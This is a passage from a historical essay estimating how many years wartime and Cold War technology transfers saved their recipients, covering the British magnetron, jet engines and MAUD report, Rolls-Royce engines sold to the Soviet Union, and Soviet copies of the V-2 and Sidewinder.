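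The British record suggests a lower figure for the magnetron. Birmingham started work on transmitting tubes soon after the war began in September 1939, and Wembley had a 10-kilowatt magnetron by August 1940. Loomis's committee was looking for a source by the summer of 1940. At the British pace, the Americans would have had an equivalent tube in the spring or summer of 1941, eight to ten months after the British gave them one.

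Without British help, American laboratories might not have found the same solution. The idea of a multicavity magnetron had been around for years without producing a useful radar. Arthur Samuel of Bell Laboratories, one of the Bell experts who met the British in October 1940, had filed a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934. Two Soviet engineers got about 300 watts at 10 centimetres in 1936 and 1937, and a Japanese company got 500 watts by 1939, both close to the output of Randall and Boot's first tube. Redhead found no sign that any Soviet radar used the Soviet tube. Griffiths (2019), in *The History Column*, says that France, Russia and Japan all had cavity magnetrons before Britain but did not pursue them. In 1940 American laboratories could easily have spent another year on a different type of tube.

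I estimate that getting the magnetron from Britain saved the United States about a year. Britain would almost certainly have shared it anyway once the United States entered the war in December 1941, fifteen months after it actually did. The saving could have been two years only if Britain would otherwise have kept the secret throughout. Most of the year saved probably carried through to the finished radar, because engineers could do little realistic testing of a microwave set until they had a strong transmitter.

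Germany captured a magnetron in February 1943, when a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam and the charge meant to destroy its radar did not go off. Without British help, German firms quickly copied the tube, even its type number, but their first microwave radar for night fighters entered service only in the last months of the war.

### The Whittle engine

The Tizard Mission told the Americans about British jet research, but they did little with the information until April 1941, when General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, visited Britain and saw that the first British jet aircraft was almost ready to fly. It flew on 15 May. Arnold asked for the engine, which the RAF officer Frank Whittle had designed, and at the beginning of October Britain flew one to the United States with drawings of a newer version and a few of Whittle's engineers.

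Arnold gave the job to General Electric because it made turbosuperchargers, which use hot exhaust gas to spin a turbine and pump air into a piston engine. Its engineers already knew about turbine blades and heat-resistant metals, the main difficulties in building a jet engine. They ran their own version of the British engine in April 1942, six and a half months after the original arrived. Two of these engines powered the first American jet flight, by the Bell XP-59A, in October 1942.

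The jet engine is a rare case with a reasonable baseline from the same country. Westinghouse was developing one for the US Navy without Whittle's design, and first ran it in March 1943, eleven months after General Electric's. It first flew in January 1944, slung under a piston-engined fighter, fifteen months after the Bell aircraft. British sharing therefore seems to have saved about a year. The baseline is imperfect, since the American government had started looking seriously at jets partly because of what it had heard about foreign work. Westinghouse's engine was also of a more difficult type, which would make the estimate too high.

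The saving made little difference to the war. The Bell jet was slower than the best American piston fighters and never saw combat. Its successor, the Lockheed P-80, first flew in January 1944 with another British engine, and only a few reached Europe before Germany surrendered. British jets entered squadron service in July 1944.

### The MAUD report

The British bomb project also began in Birmingham. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees from the Nazis, and the authorities kept them away from the radar work in the same department. In March 1940 the two calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235. The MAUD Committee checked their work for over a year. Its report of July 1941 concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

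American physicists were working on uranium too, but their official committee had mostly looked at reactors for power. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, received the British papers and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, who ran the Birmingham department, flew to the United States in August 1941, mainly to discuss radar. Redhead mentions that he told the Americans about a modification that raised a magnetron's efficiency from 12 to 55 per cent. Oliphant also discovered what Briggs had done and told the country's leading physicists that a bomb was possible and urgent. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, received the final report in early October and took its conclusions to Roosevelt within a week. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. On 6 December, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush's group reorganised the work around building a bomb.

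Stalin's government left its stolen copy of the MAUD report unused for most of a year. The Americans acted on theirs because Vannevar Bush had access to the president, a research organisation already at work and the money to expand it. They also had Oliphant, who could argue with sceptics in person.

I think the report most likely saved the United States a few months, though a year is possible. It affected when the whole American programme began, so a later decision would have delayed the plutonium and uranium plants as well as the design. But a review under the physicist Arthur Compton was already under way, plutonium research at Berkeley was promising, and Pearl Harbor would have freed money for any serious weapon. Even a six-month delay would have moved the first American test from July 1945 to January 1946, two months after the planned date for the invasion of Japan.

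The report was also too optimistic, which may have made it more persuasive. Producing the material for a bomb took until 1945, longer than the committee had estimated, and cost far more.

### How the United States overtook Britain

The United States began to overtake Britain in radar almost immediately. The two main British manufacturers had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. By the end of the war, Redhead estimates, six or more American companies and one Canadian company had made well over a million. The Radiation Laboratory grew to 3,500 people, developed more than 100 radar systems, and designed equipment worth $1.5 billion to industry. The American Physical Society credits it with half the radar used in the war, though this figure comes from a page celebrating the laboratory and is probably generous. The British had run a magnetron at 3 centimetres by September 1940, but American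 bombers got 3-centimetre radar in October 1943, shortly before the RAF did. Britain also adopted an American night-fighter radar for its Mosquito aircraft.

The British had been ahead in work that a few good physicists could do in a university with a workshop. Wembley drilled its early tubes using the chamber of a Colt revolver as a guide, because the holes were in the right places. The next stage needed factories, thousands of trained engineers and a lot of money, and the United States had far more of all three, out of range of German bombers. By 1941 Japanese engineers had an all-metal magnetron very similar to the British one, but they could not make it in quantity because they were short of magnet material and manufacturing plant.

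Britain lost its lead on the bomb in about a year. In October 1941 Roosevelt proposed a joint effort, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little enthusiasm. By the summer of 1942 British officials were warning Churchill that they would soon have little to offer. The Americans restricted the exchange early in 1943, and the British rejoined, as junior partners, only after Churchill and Roosevelt reached an agreement at Quebec that August. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo 2023) names Frisch, Peierls and the mathematician William Penney among those who joined the Manhattan Project.

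British sharing did not give the United States a lasting lead in jet engines. General Electric ran an engine of about 4,000 pounds of thrust in early 1944, well above anything in British service, but Rolls-Royce had a more powerful one, the Nene, that autumn. American firms were still taking licences for British engines after the war. Engine design needed far fewer people than the atomic bomb did, and Britain had kept its design teams at home.

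### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which banned giving information about nuclear weapons to any foreign country. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised Churchill, and the arrest of the spy Alan Nunn May had weakened the British case.

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. Penney led the design, and he and his colleagues wrote down what they remembered of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, who had described the same bomb to Moscow, was by then working at the British atomic research centre at Harwell and advised them until his arrest in 1950. Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, seven years after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had taken four years, relying on documents rather than on people who had worked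 on the American bomb.

| | Soviet Union | Britain | British delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale programme or decision to build | August 1945 | January 1947 | 17 months |
| First plutonium production reactor starts | June 1948 | October 1950 | 28 months |
| First test | August 1949 | October 1952 | 37 months |

Nearly half of the three-year difference arose before Britain formally decided to build a bomb. Another eleven months came from building the reactor more slowly, and the last nine from the longer time between starting the reactor and testing the bomb. The first figure makes the British look slightly slower to decide than they were, because before 1947 they had already decided in principle to build a plutonium reactor. Hopes of renewed American help may have made the government slower to commit.

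The British had worked on design at Los Alamos, but plutonium production set the date of their test, and General Groves had kept them away from the American plutonium plants at Hanford. They had to design their own production reactors and the chemical plant to extract the plutonium, which was ready only months before the test. On plutonium production they were probably no better off than the Soviets, whose spies had told them something about it. The dates therefore do not show that papers are more useful than people.

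Priority seems to explain most of the rest of Britain's delay. Britain could draw on uranium from the Belgian Congo under its wartime arrangements with the Americans, an advantage the Soviets lacked in 1945, but it was still slower. After the war it was short of money, steel, fuel and engineers, and the bomb competed with houses, power stations and exports. Stalin had allowed no such competition. The comparison can't separate a government's willingness to spend from its ability to, because Stalin's readiness to let his people go hungry also gave him more to spend. It does suggest that Penney's team could have had a design ready well before 1952 if there had been plutonium to put in it.

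### The agreement of 1958

Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, five years after the United States and without American designs. By then the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, and President Eisenhower wanted closer cooperation with allies. In July 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange weapon designs. The amended law reserved such exchanges for allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified.

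The first two British bombs therefore came too early to benefit from the agreement. It saved time on the next step, which was to make hydrogen warheads small and light enough to be practical. Britain had tested only a handful of hydrogen bombs when it joined a moratorium on nuclear tests late in 1958, so it could not easily have proved a compact design of its own. Instead it adapted an American warhead to build in its own factories, and RAF bombers were carrying it by the early 1960s.

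## How much did bought British engines shorten the Soviet lag in jet fighters?

In 1947 Britain sold the Soviet Union 55 jet engines. Soviet engineers copied them without a licence, and their copy of the more powerful type, the Rolls-Royce Nene, powered the MiG-15 fighter that American pilots faced over Korea. The purchase probably gave the Soviet Union a fighter of that quality one to three years sooner than its own engines would have.

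### Soviet engines in 1946

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The turbine blades must keep their shape while spinning in gas at about 850 degrees Celsius, so how hard the engine can run and how long it lasts depend largely on the blade metal.

The Soviet Union started with two German engines, the Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, which it captured along with factories and engineers, much as it did with German rockets. Germany had been short of rare metals during the war, and its engines wore out quickly. The Soviet-built Jumo officially ran for 25 hours between overhauls, but the real figure was closer to 17. It gave about 900 kilograms of thrust, compared with about 2,270 for the British Nene.

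Getting more thrust from the German engines was difficult. German engineers at a plant near Kuybyshev, on the Volga, tried to raise the BMW engine's thrust to 1,050 kilograms, according to Sobolev and Khazanov's *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*. They could not get the German blade alloy, so they used a Soviet one. The engine lasted 100 hours at its normal thrust, but at the higher thrust its blades failed within 25 hours.

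The first jet engine designed in the Soviet Union, Arkhip Lyulka's TR-1, ran in August 1946. It produced less thrust and used more fuel than planned, and in September 1947 the government cancelled the bomber that depended on it. The air force had asked for a fighter that could reach 1,000 kilometres an hour and stay in the air for about an hour, but no engine in Soviet production could power one.

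### The decision to sell

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow ordered 20 Nenes and Derwents (a smaller Rolls-Royce engine) in the spring of 1946 without inquiring first. It warned that a refusal would damage relations and end any hope of buying Soviet timber, which Britain needed. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, exclaimed to colleagues "How mad we are!" at the idea of selling at all, and cautioned the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that Soviet copies could appear within three to five years.

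The Air Ministry was less worried. British manufacturers were already working on more powerful engines, and the ministry reported that Rolls-Royce was confident of keeping "several steps ahead" of any customer. Britain was also deep in debt. The Nene had come off the secret list, and a junior minister later told Parliament that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy (Hansard, 1948).

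Attlee's government hesitated over the sale, according to A. R. W. Low, a minister in the Conservative government that followed it (Hansard, 1953). The Soviets had also asked for the right to manufacture the engines, and in July 1946 the government classified all such rights as secret. It withheld the export licence for the engines themselves for several months on security grounds, then gave way that autumn under Soviet pressure. It banned further exports in March 1948, after the last engine had left.

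Accounts differ on how many engines Britain sold. The minister of supply, George Strauss, told the Commons that it sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1949), and he repeated those figures in 1951. His earlier statement (Hansard, 1948) lists licences for 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, which matches the total of 25. Other accounts give 15, 35 or 40 Nenes. The figure of 35 appears in Flight International's report of the 1953 debate, but Low said 25 in that debate, so at least one of the rival numbers began as a misprint.

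### How Soviet engineers copied the engines

A Soviet delegation visited British factories in December 1946. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020) lists its members as the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and the metallurgist S. T. Kishkin. In January they reported that German work was far more modest than British work, and praised Nimonic 80, the nickel-chromium alloy that Rolls-Royce used for its turbine blades. On 15 February 1947 the Soviet government secretly decided to copy both engines. The first ten Derwents left England on 21 March.

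It is unclear how much technical documentation came with the engines. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* mentions some, and Placha Hetman writes that Soviet intelligence obtained some. Low insisted that the drawings and manufacturing data had stayed secret. Seventeen Soviet engineers trained at the Rolls-Royce works in Derby in 1947, but only to maintain and repair the engines. Whatever documents the Soviets received, they still had to work out the metallurgy for themselves.

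The Soviet copy of the Derwent, the RD-500, is better documented. Klimov's engineers took the Derwent apart, measured it, made metric drawings and analysed the materials fairly quickly. Then they had to find a substitute for Nimonic 80. The blades needed a metal that was strong when hot and resisted creep, the slow stretching of a part under constant load. The Soviet alloy they chose matched Nimonic's strength at high temperature but crept much faster.

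The first Soviet copy ran on 31 December 1947, ten and a half months after the decision to make it. Its fuel burned unevenly, possibly because the engineers had altered the British fuel system, and this cracked the combustion chambers. They fixed the problem by September 1948, when the engine passed a 100-hour acceptance test.

Production went badly at first. Inspectors rejected about 30 per cent of the turbine blades, and those that passed could still stretch dangerously in use. Few engines reached 100 hours between overhauls. Factory No. 500 in Moscow initially spent 20,000 hours of labor on each engine. That fell to 7,900 by November 1948 and about 4,700 by March 1949, close to the target of 4,000. Placha Hetman dates the 7,900 figure to November 1947, but the first copy had not yet run then. Factory No. 500 built 97 engines in 1948 and 462 in 1949, and a plant in Kazan added about 300.

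Having the engine spared the Soviets most of the design work, but their workers still had to learn to make it. That learning took about a year and a half and cut the labor in each engine by three quarters. George Wigg, a Labour MP who defended the sale in the 1953 debate, argued that the real secret was the "know-how", which the Soviets could not get even from the engine. He was right about the blades, but the Soviets learned enough from the engine to have a usable copy of the Derwent within 18 months of the first shipment.

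The Nene copy, the RD-45, had similar early problems, unsurprisingly, since this version of the Derwent was a scaled-down Nene. Klimov's team then enlarged the combustion chambers and turbine and increased the airflow. The resulting engine, the VK-1, gave about 19 per cent more thrust than the Nene.

### The MiG-15

Mikoyan's design bureau built the MiG-15 around the Nene, and the prototype first flew on 30 December 1947. It probably had a British Nene. Placha Hetman says it had the Soviet copy, but the first Nenes he lists reached Murmansk only that November, and nobody could have copied one in a few weeks. Buying finished engines therefore also saved time by letting Mikoyan test his aircraft while Klimov was still learning to make the engine.

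According to Low, the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons by October 1949, and Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene engine in large numbers. This was three years after Bevin made his forecast, and at the early end of the period he predicted. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the Soviets had hundreds of MiG-15s.

The MiG-15 outclassed most of the aircraft it met in Korea. In level flight it was 100 miles an hour faster than the American F-80C. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was a marked improvement on the one Britain had sold and "superior to any jet engine we have today". Vandenberg had budgets to defend, so he may have overstated the engine's quality. But British examiners also found that some captured MiG engines were copies developed for more thrust, according to Hansard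 (1951).

Only the American F-86 Sabre could match the MiG-15. The Sabre had entered service earlier in 1949 than the MiG-15, so the Soviet lag in fighters was by then only months. The time saved mattered in the Korean War, because a two-year delay would have kept the MiG-15 out of squadrons until October 1951, well into the war.

### The British estimate of two years

In April 1953 Duncan Sandys, the Conservative minister of supply, told the Commons that the sale had cut Britain's lead in this kind of engine "by about two years" (Hansard, 1953). Low explained in June that the lead had been about five years in 1946 and "three years or less" in 1949.

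If a five-year lead meant that the Soviets would have matched the British engines of 1946 in 1951, then they were about two years early, since they had copies in quantity production by October 1949. But Low did not say how anyone had arrived at five years. The dates he gave show how quickly the Soviets copied the Nene, but not how long they would have needed without it. His two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the five years covered jet engines in general, while the three years applied only to "this type of engine". He added that Britain had since developed engines along other lines.

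Sandys made his statement during a party quarrel. At a Conservative meeting in March, a councillor had claimed that improvements to British jet engines appeared in Soviet ones within a month. When Wigg asked about this in the Commons, Sandys denied it, then brought up the engines Labour had sold. It suited Sandys to present the loss as large, because Labour had approved the sale. It also suited American critics of British trade. In September 1951 Senator James Kem told the US Senate that the engine in a captured MiG was British-made, according to *Attack On Britain By U.S. Senator*, a contemporary newspaper report on Papers Past. The British Embassy denied this.

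Labour members had the opposite motive. Wigg called the Nene obsolete, and Emanuel Shinwell, a former minister, had argued in 1950 that the Soviets could have obtained the information from their own sources. Another Labour member, Julian Snow, said that the aircraft industry's representatives had told a parliamentary committee that the sale gave away no technical secrets. Low asked him for the passage, but the debate ended before Snow could supply it. Even if the representatives did say this, the industry had exports to protect.

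Sobolev and Khazanov's account of the German engineers near Kuybyshev can be used to check the politicians' claims. Besides the BMW engine, those engineers were developing a larger Junkers design, the Jumo 012, which gave almost the same thrust as the Nene. Late in 1948 one of its turbine blades broke in the 94th hour of a 100-hour state test. With another few months of work it might have passed, and factories could then have been producing it in 1950, about a year after the Nene copy. By thrust alone, then, the British engines saved the Soviets about a year.

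But the Jumo 012 weighed 50% more than the Nene copy, which matters a great deal in a small fighter, and no lighter Soviet engine was close to ready. Lyulka's next design, the AL-5, flamed out when the pilot throttled back on a fighter prototype's first flight in June 1951, and the air force never adopted it. A Soviet fighter as good as the MiG-15 might therefore not have appeared until 1951 or 1952. Sandys's figure of two years falls in the middle of this range, even though he had a political reason to give a high one.

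The comparison is imperfect because the purchase also affected the German team. The CIA report *Turbojet and Turboprop Development Project at Zavod No. 2, Kuybyshev* notes that the Soviets gave the engineers test results from the Nene to help them reduce their own engine's fuel consumption. But the team lacked precision instruments and test benches, and Moscow would presumably have given it more of both without a Nene to copy.

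### The same engine in the United States and China

Pratt & Whitney, an American company that had made piston engines during the war, bought a licence for the Nene and built it as the J42. The licence gave it the right to the drawings and manufacturing data, which Britain had refused the Soviets. The J42 powered the US Navy's Grumman Panther, which first flew in November 1947, five weeks before the MiG-15, and reached squadrons in 1949. The licence seems to have put the Americans only a few months ahead of the Soviets, who worked from finished engines. Soviet urgency probably explains part of this small gap, since Stalin could order factories to make an engine that took five times the labor it should have. A licence also helps with quality, which dates don't measure, and Pratt & Whitney did not have to invent a blade alloy.

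China got its engines from the Soviet Union on much better terms than the Soviets had got theirs from Britain. Under licence, it built the WP-5, a version of the VK-1 with an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. China began production in 1956 with Soviet help and a complete set of drawings, about eight years after the Soviets had started making their copy of the Nene. The engine was out of date by then, but China had hardly any aircraft industry in 1949, so the licence must have saved it many years on that engine. Later Soviet licences covered the more advanced engines of the MiG-21, but Moscow withdrew its technical support when the two governments fell out. Chinese engineers had to continue alone, and the country's industry struggled with jet engines for decades.

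The Soviet Union sold Poland a licence for its copy of the Nene in 1955, although it had never paid Rolls-Royce for one. Ministers had told Parliament about the copying in 1951, so Rolls-Royce can hardly have first learned of it in 1958, when, according to Placha Hetman, its director Whitney Straight looked over a MiG-15 in Beijing. Rolls-Royce wanted £200 million in compensation but never received it.

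### A copied bomber that came late

The Soviets had already copied an entire aircraft. Three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the war, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, the first on 29 July, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the USSR*. The Soviets kept all three. Stalin wanted a bomber like the B-29, but the designer Andrei Tupolev's own project was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Boyne, 2009) describes the June 1945 order for Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead, with the support of all Soviet industry.

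The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, flew in May 1947, just under two years after the order. It entered service in 1949, and by 1950 the Soviets had more than 270. The Americans had been flying B-29s in combat since June 1944, so the Soviet lag was about five years even with three complete B-29s to copy.

By then the Tu-4 was vulnerable to jet fighters. It was a copy of the B-29, and in Korea a MiG-15 that broke through the American escort shot down or damaged a B-29 nearly every time, according to a New York Times analyst of the day. The Tu-4 could reach most major American targets only by flying one way from Arctic airfields. Soviet jet and turboprop bombers began replacing it in 1954, according to the aviation website MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*. Still, it gave the Soviet Union a way to carry its first atomic weapons several years before the country had a better bomber.

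Nobody can say how late Tupolev's own bomber would have been, so any figure for the time saved is a guess. The larger gain may have been to industry. Boyne argues that the Tu-4 modernised Soviet aviation from the design bureaus down to the smallest parts suppliers. An industry that had just learned to reproduce American instruments and materials was better prepared to reproduce a British engine.

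### Did copying delay Soviet engine design?

Some defenders of the sale argued that it had harmed the Soviets. The Nene has a centrifugal compressor, a spinning wheel that flings air outwards, which makes the engine wide. In an axial compressor, air passes straight back through rows of small blades, so the engine can be slimmer and more efficient. The captured German engines were axial, as are nearly all later engines for fast aircraft. If the Nene drew Soviet engineers away from axial engines, the purchase would have delayed their next generation of aircraft.

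There is some evidence that buying British engines slowed Soviet work on axial engines. Sobolev and Khazanov report that the government stopped work on the Jumo 012, an axial engine, because the Nene copy was lighter and gave the same thrust. Engel (2000), in *We are not concerned who the buyer is*, notes that Soviet bombers in the early 1950s still lacked advanced axial engines like those Rolls-Royce was making, and so lacked range.

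Low rejected the argument. He had found no sign that the Soviets had reduced their work on axial engines, and he asked why they would have used the Nene if they had had anything better. He had also seen no evidence that British experts had recommended the sale as a distraction. He did not know that the Jumo 012 had suffered, but he was right about the general effort. Lyulka kept working on axial engines. The German team turned the Jumo 012 into a turboprop, a jet engine that drives a propeller, which passed its state test in 1950 and flew on a Tu-4 test aircraft in 1951. With their Soviet colleagues they then developed a 12,000-horsepower turboprop for the Tu-95 bomber. Its turbine used a Nimonic alloy, the metal that had held up the copying of the Derwent and was by then available for a Soviet design.

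On May Day 1954 the Soviets flew about a dozen large jet bombers over Red Square. Western agents in the crowd filmed them, and the film showed axial engines that appeared far more powerful than the Rolls-Royce Avon, whose export Washington was then trying to restrict. Britain had sold the Soviet Union no axial engines. If copying the Nene had delayed Soviet work on axial engines, the delay was over within about five years of the MiG-15 entering service.

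## How did missile transfers work out for the Soviet Union and China?

The Soviet Union took over part of Germany's missile industry in 1945, and its copy of the German V-2 entered service in 1950. A missile of wholly Soviet design would probably have come two to four years later. The Soviets also copied an American Sidewinder air-to-air missile that China recovered in 1958, which probably saved them another year or two. By then the Soviets were giving China missiles and nuclear technology. They stopped in 1960 with much of the work unfinished, but China still tested an atomic bomb in 1964, perhaps four or five years sooner than it could have alone.

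### What the Soviets found in Germany

The V-2 was the first large ballistic missile, a rocket that burns its fuel early in the flight and coasts the rest of the way along an arc. It first flew successfully in October 1942, after three failures, and had a range of about 300 kilometres. Its engine produced about 27 tons of thrust, compared with one and a half tons for the most powerful Soviet rocket engine at the end of the war.

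Soviet rocket research had been more active in the 1930s. Sergei Korolev, who later led the design of Soviet missiles, and Valentin Glushko, who designed their engines, worked at a state rocket institute. During Stalin's purges the secret police arrested them both and shot the institute's former director and his deputy. Korolev spent months digging in an Arctic gold mine. Georgy Tyulin, an artillery officer who later helped run the space programme, believed that without the arrests Soviet rocketry would have reached a very high level by the late 1930s. He probably overestimated it, since Glushko's engines at the time produced at most 600 kilograms of thrust.

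The Soviets first examined a V-2 in August 1944, when the Red Army reached a German test range near Dębica in Poland. Within about two months, engineers at a Moscow aviation institute had worked out the missile's layout and trajectories from wreckage and recommended building a copy. Aleksei Shakhurin, who ran the aviation industry, disbanded the team in November after leading aircraft designers told him they saw no military use for rockets in the near future.

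Soviet troops entered Peenemünde, the missile research centre on the Baltic, in May 1945 and found it almost deserted. Wernher von Braun, its technical head, had surrendered to the Americans with about 500 colleagues and thirteen years of documents. American troops had also removed parts for about 100 missiles from the underground factory near Nordhausen before the Soviets arrived. The Soviets still found partly assembled V-2s there, more than fifty tested combustion chambers at another site, and a large set of drawings in Czechoslovakia.

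The Soviets also recruited Germans. The most useful was Helmut Gröttrup, who had been assistant to the head of the guidance laboratory at Peenemünde and did not want to leave Germany. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, he took charge of hundreds of Germans, whose main job was to make a full set of V-2 drawings and restart production. Flightworthy missiles were coming off the line in 1946.

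On 13 May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered the missile work moved to the Soviet Union. Gröttrup and his senior colleagues found out at four in the morning on 22 October, when the Soviets began putting Germans and their belongings on trains. The trains carried about 150 rocket specialists and their families, along with thousands of people from other industries.

### The R-1 and the time it saved

Korolev was unenthusiastic about the R-1, as the Soviets called their copy of the V-2. He thought the German missile clumsy, and two of his engineers had already begun designing one with twice the range. Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, insisted on building the copy first. According to *The Race to Capture V-2s after the Defeat of Germany*, an online discussion that draws on the memoirs of the guidance engineer Boris Chertok, he did so because reproducing the missile with the materials and tools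 they had, though difficult, would build the engineers' expertise. Chertok recalled that the Germans had used 86 kinds of steel, of which Soviet industry could match 32.

Soviet crews, with German help, launched reassembled V-2s in October 1947. The R-1 first flew successfully a year later and entered service in November 1950, six years after Germany started firing V-2s at Paris and London.

The German programme gives a rough baseline for the time the Soviets saved. In December 1937 the Germans launched a test rocket whose engine produced one and a half tons of thrust, about as much as Soviet engines did in 1945. The V-2 first flew successfully four years and ten months later. At that pace, a Soviet programme that started in May 1946 would have flown its own V-2 in March 1951. The R-1 flew in October 1948, so the German plants, parts and people saved nearly two and a half years.

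Unlike the Germans, the Soviets would have known from the start that such a missile worked. But their industry was in ruins, and without captured missiles to show Stalin, Korolev might have waited years for money. A saving of four years is therefore as plausible as a saving of two.

It is hard to say how much of the saving came from the Germans who moved to Russia. According to War on the Rocks, the memoirs of leading Soviet figures barely mention them, and the most cited memoir claims Soviet specialists had mastered the fundamentals by 1947. National pride may explain some of this, but most of the Germans ended up on an island in Lake Seliger, 240 kilometres from Moscow, where they drew up proposals that Soviet designers could use or ignore. The Germans had gone home by the time Korolev's team began full development of an intercontinental missile in 1954. They probably helped most in the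 first two years, when the Soviets were still learning to assemble and launch the V-2.

### Why the Americans did not get there first

The V-2 design took the Soviets only part of the way to an intercontinental missile. Korolev's team extended its range in steps, to 600 kilometres with the R-2 and 1,200 with the R-5, as Glushko raised the engine's thrust from 27 tons to 44. When he tried a much larger combustion chamber, the fuel burned unstably, so he used one set of pumps to feed four smaller chambers.

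The R-7 used five of these engines, one in a central rocket and one in each of four boosters around it. The crew lit all five on the ground because the designers did not yet trust an engine to start at high altitude. The first R-7 failed in May 1957. On 21 August another flew about 6,000 kilometres to Kamchatka, twenty times the range of the V-2, giving the Soviet Union the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

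The Americans had started in a better position, with von Braun, his documents and parts for a hundred missiles. They launched a V-2 in New Mexico in April 1946, eighteen months before the Soviets launched theirs. But the army had little for von Braun's team to do. The War Zone's *The V-2 Rocket* describes the rudimentary living conditions at Fort Bliss in Texas, which the Germans complained about. The team's first new American missile, the Redstone, did not fly until 1953 and had about the same range as the V-2.

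Long-range missiles were the responsibility of a different service, the US Air Force. It had paid the aircraft company Convair to study one, but cancelled the project in 1947 when money was short. American bombers could already reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia, so a missile that might miss its target by miles was hard to justify. Stalin had no comparable bases near the United States, and his Tu-4 bombers lacked the range for a return trip, so he had much more reason to fund a missile.

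The Air Force began to hurry only in the mid-1950s, when physicists promised hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile of reasonable size. Its Atlas missile, which Convair designed without von Braun's team, first flew its full range in November 1958, fifteen months after the R-7. If the Air Force had kept paying Convair after 1947, the Americans might well have been first, but they would have needed a much bigger rocket to carry the heavy warheads of the time. Korolev built the R-7 big enough to carry such warheads, so it could also launch satellites.

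Captured V-2 technology therefore mattered less to the ICBM race than when each government decided to fund an ICBM. Von Braun's documents did not explain how to build a light warhead or bring it back through the atmosphere at several times the V-2's speed. The Soviets had an ICBM first, but the R-7 took many hours to prepare for launch, and they built only a handful of launch pads for it. By the early 1960s the Americans had far more ICBMs ready to fire.

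### The Sidewinder

The Sidewinder homes on an aircraft's hot exhaust, which a detector in its nose picks up through a spinning patterned disc. The pattern interrupts the signal, and the electronics use the interruptions to work out the target's direction. The fins then steer the missile according to how fast that direction is changing. Small notched wheels on the tail fins spin in the airstream, acting as gyroscopes that keep the missile from rolling. All this fits into a tube about 13 centimetres across.

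In 1958, Taiwan's American-built F-86 fighters fought Chinese MiG-17s over the Taiwan Strait. The MiGs could fly higher and faster, and the F-86s often failed to get within gun range. According to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*, the United States rushed Sidewinder missiles to Taiwan in response.

The Soviets copied the Sidewinder missile, but accounts differ on how they got one. According to MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets*, a Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 on 28 September 1958 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with the missile stuck in his aircraft. The EurAsian Times writes that the Chinese rushed it to the Soviets.

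*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history drawn from Chinese and Russian archives, describes a long quarrel over the missile. The Chinese first ignored the Soviet request for it, then replied that they were still studying it. When they handed it over several months later, they had reassembled it wrongly, and the heat-sensing element was missing. Much of this account comes from the memoirs of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had fallen out with China by the time he dictated them, but the delay fits what else is known of relations between the two governments that winter.

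Air & Space Magazine credits stolen plans instead, and reports that the Soviet copy, the K-13, was so faithful that it even had the Sidewinder's part numbers. But manufacturers often mark part numbers on the parts, so the Soviets could have copied them from either a missile or plans. They may well have had both the missile and some documents.

The K-13 entered service around 1960, about four years after the Sidewinder. Soviet engineers were already developing a larger heat-seeking missile, the K-8, for interceptors that defended Soviet territory, and it entered service a year or two after the K-13. Even without American technology, the Soviet Union would have had a heat-seeking missile by about 1962. A small, cheap missile for ordinary fighters would probably have taken longer.

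The Sidewinder also taught Soviet engineers things that the date does not reflect. One of them, Gennady Sokolovsky, called it "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". China had the Sidewinder first but got much less out of it. Its version, the PL-2, copied the Soviet K-13 and came several years after it.

### What the Soviet Union gave China

China began with a few good scientists and very little industry. Qian Sanqiang, who led its nuclear research, had worked in Paris for over a decade with the physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum. Qian Xuesen, who led missile research, had made his name as a rocket expert in the United States.

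In August 1956 China asked Moscow for comprehensive help with missiles. Moscow offered to train fifty students and to send teachers and manuals. A Chinese report that October estimated that on those terms the country would need at least seven or eight years before it could develop and produce missiles, which meant 1963 or 1964.

Moscow soon offered much more. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated his rivals' attempt to remove him, and the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, supported him at once. Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev made the agreement of 15 October 1957 in return for that support. In it, the Soviets promised sample missiles, equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints.

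Two trains with R-2 missiles and their equipment reached the Chinese border that December, and 103 Soviet specialists followed. By July 1958 they and their first pupils had trained 1,357 Chinese soldiers. The R-2 was already obsolete in the Soviet Union. Qian Xuesen told the soldiers it was a teaching tool that would let them "avoid detours".

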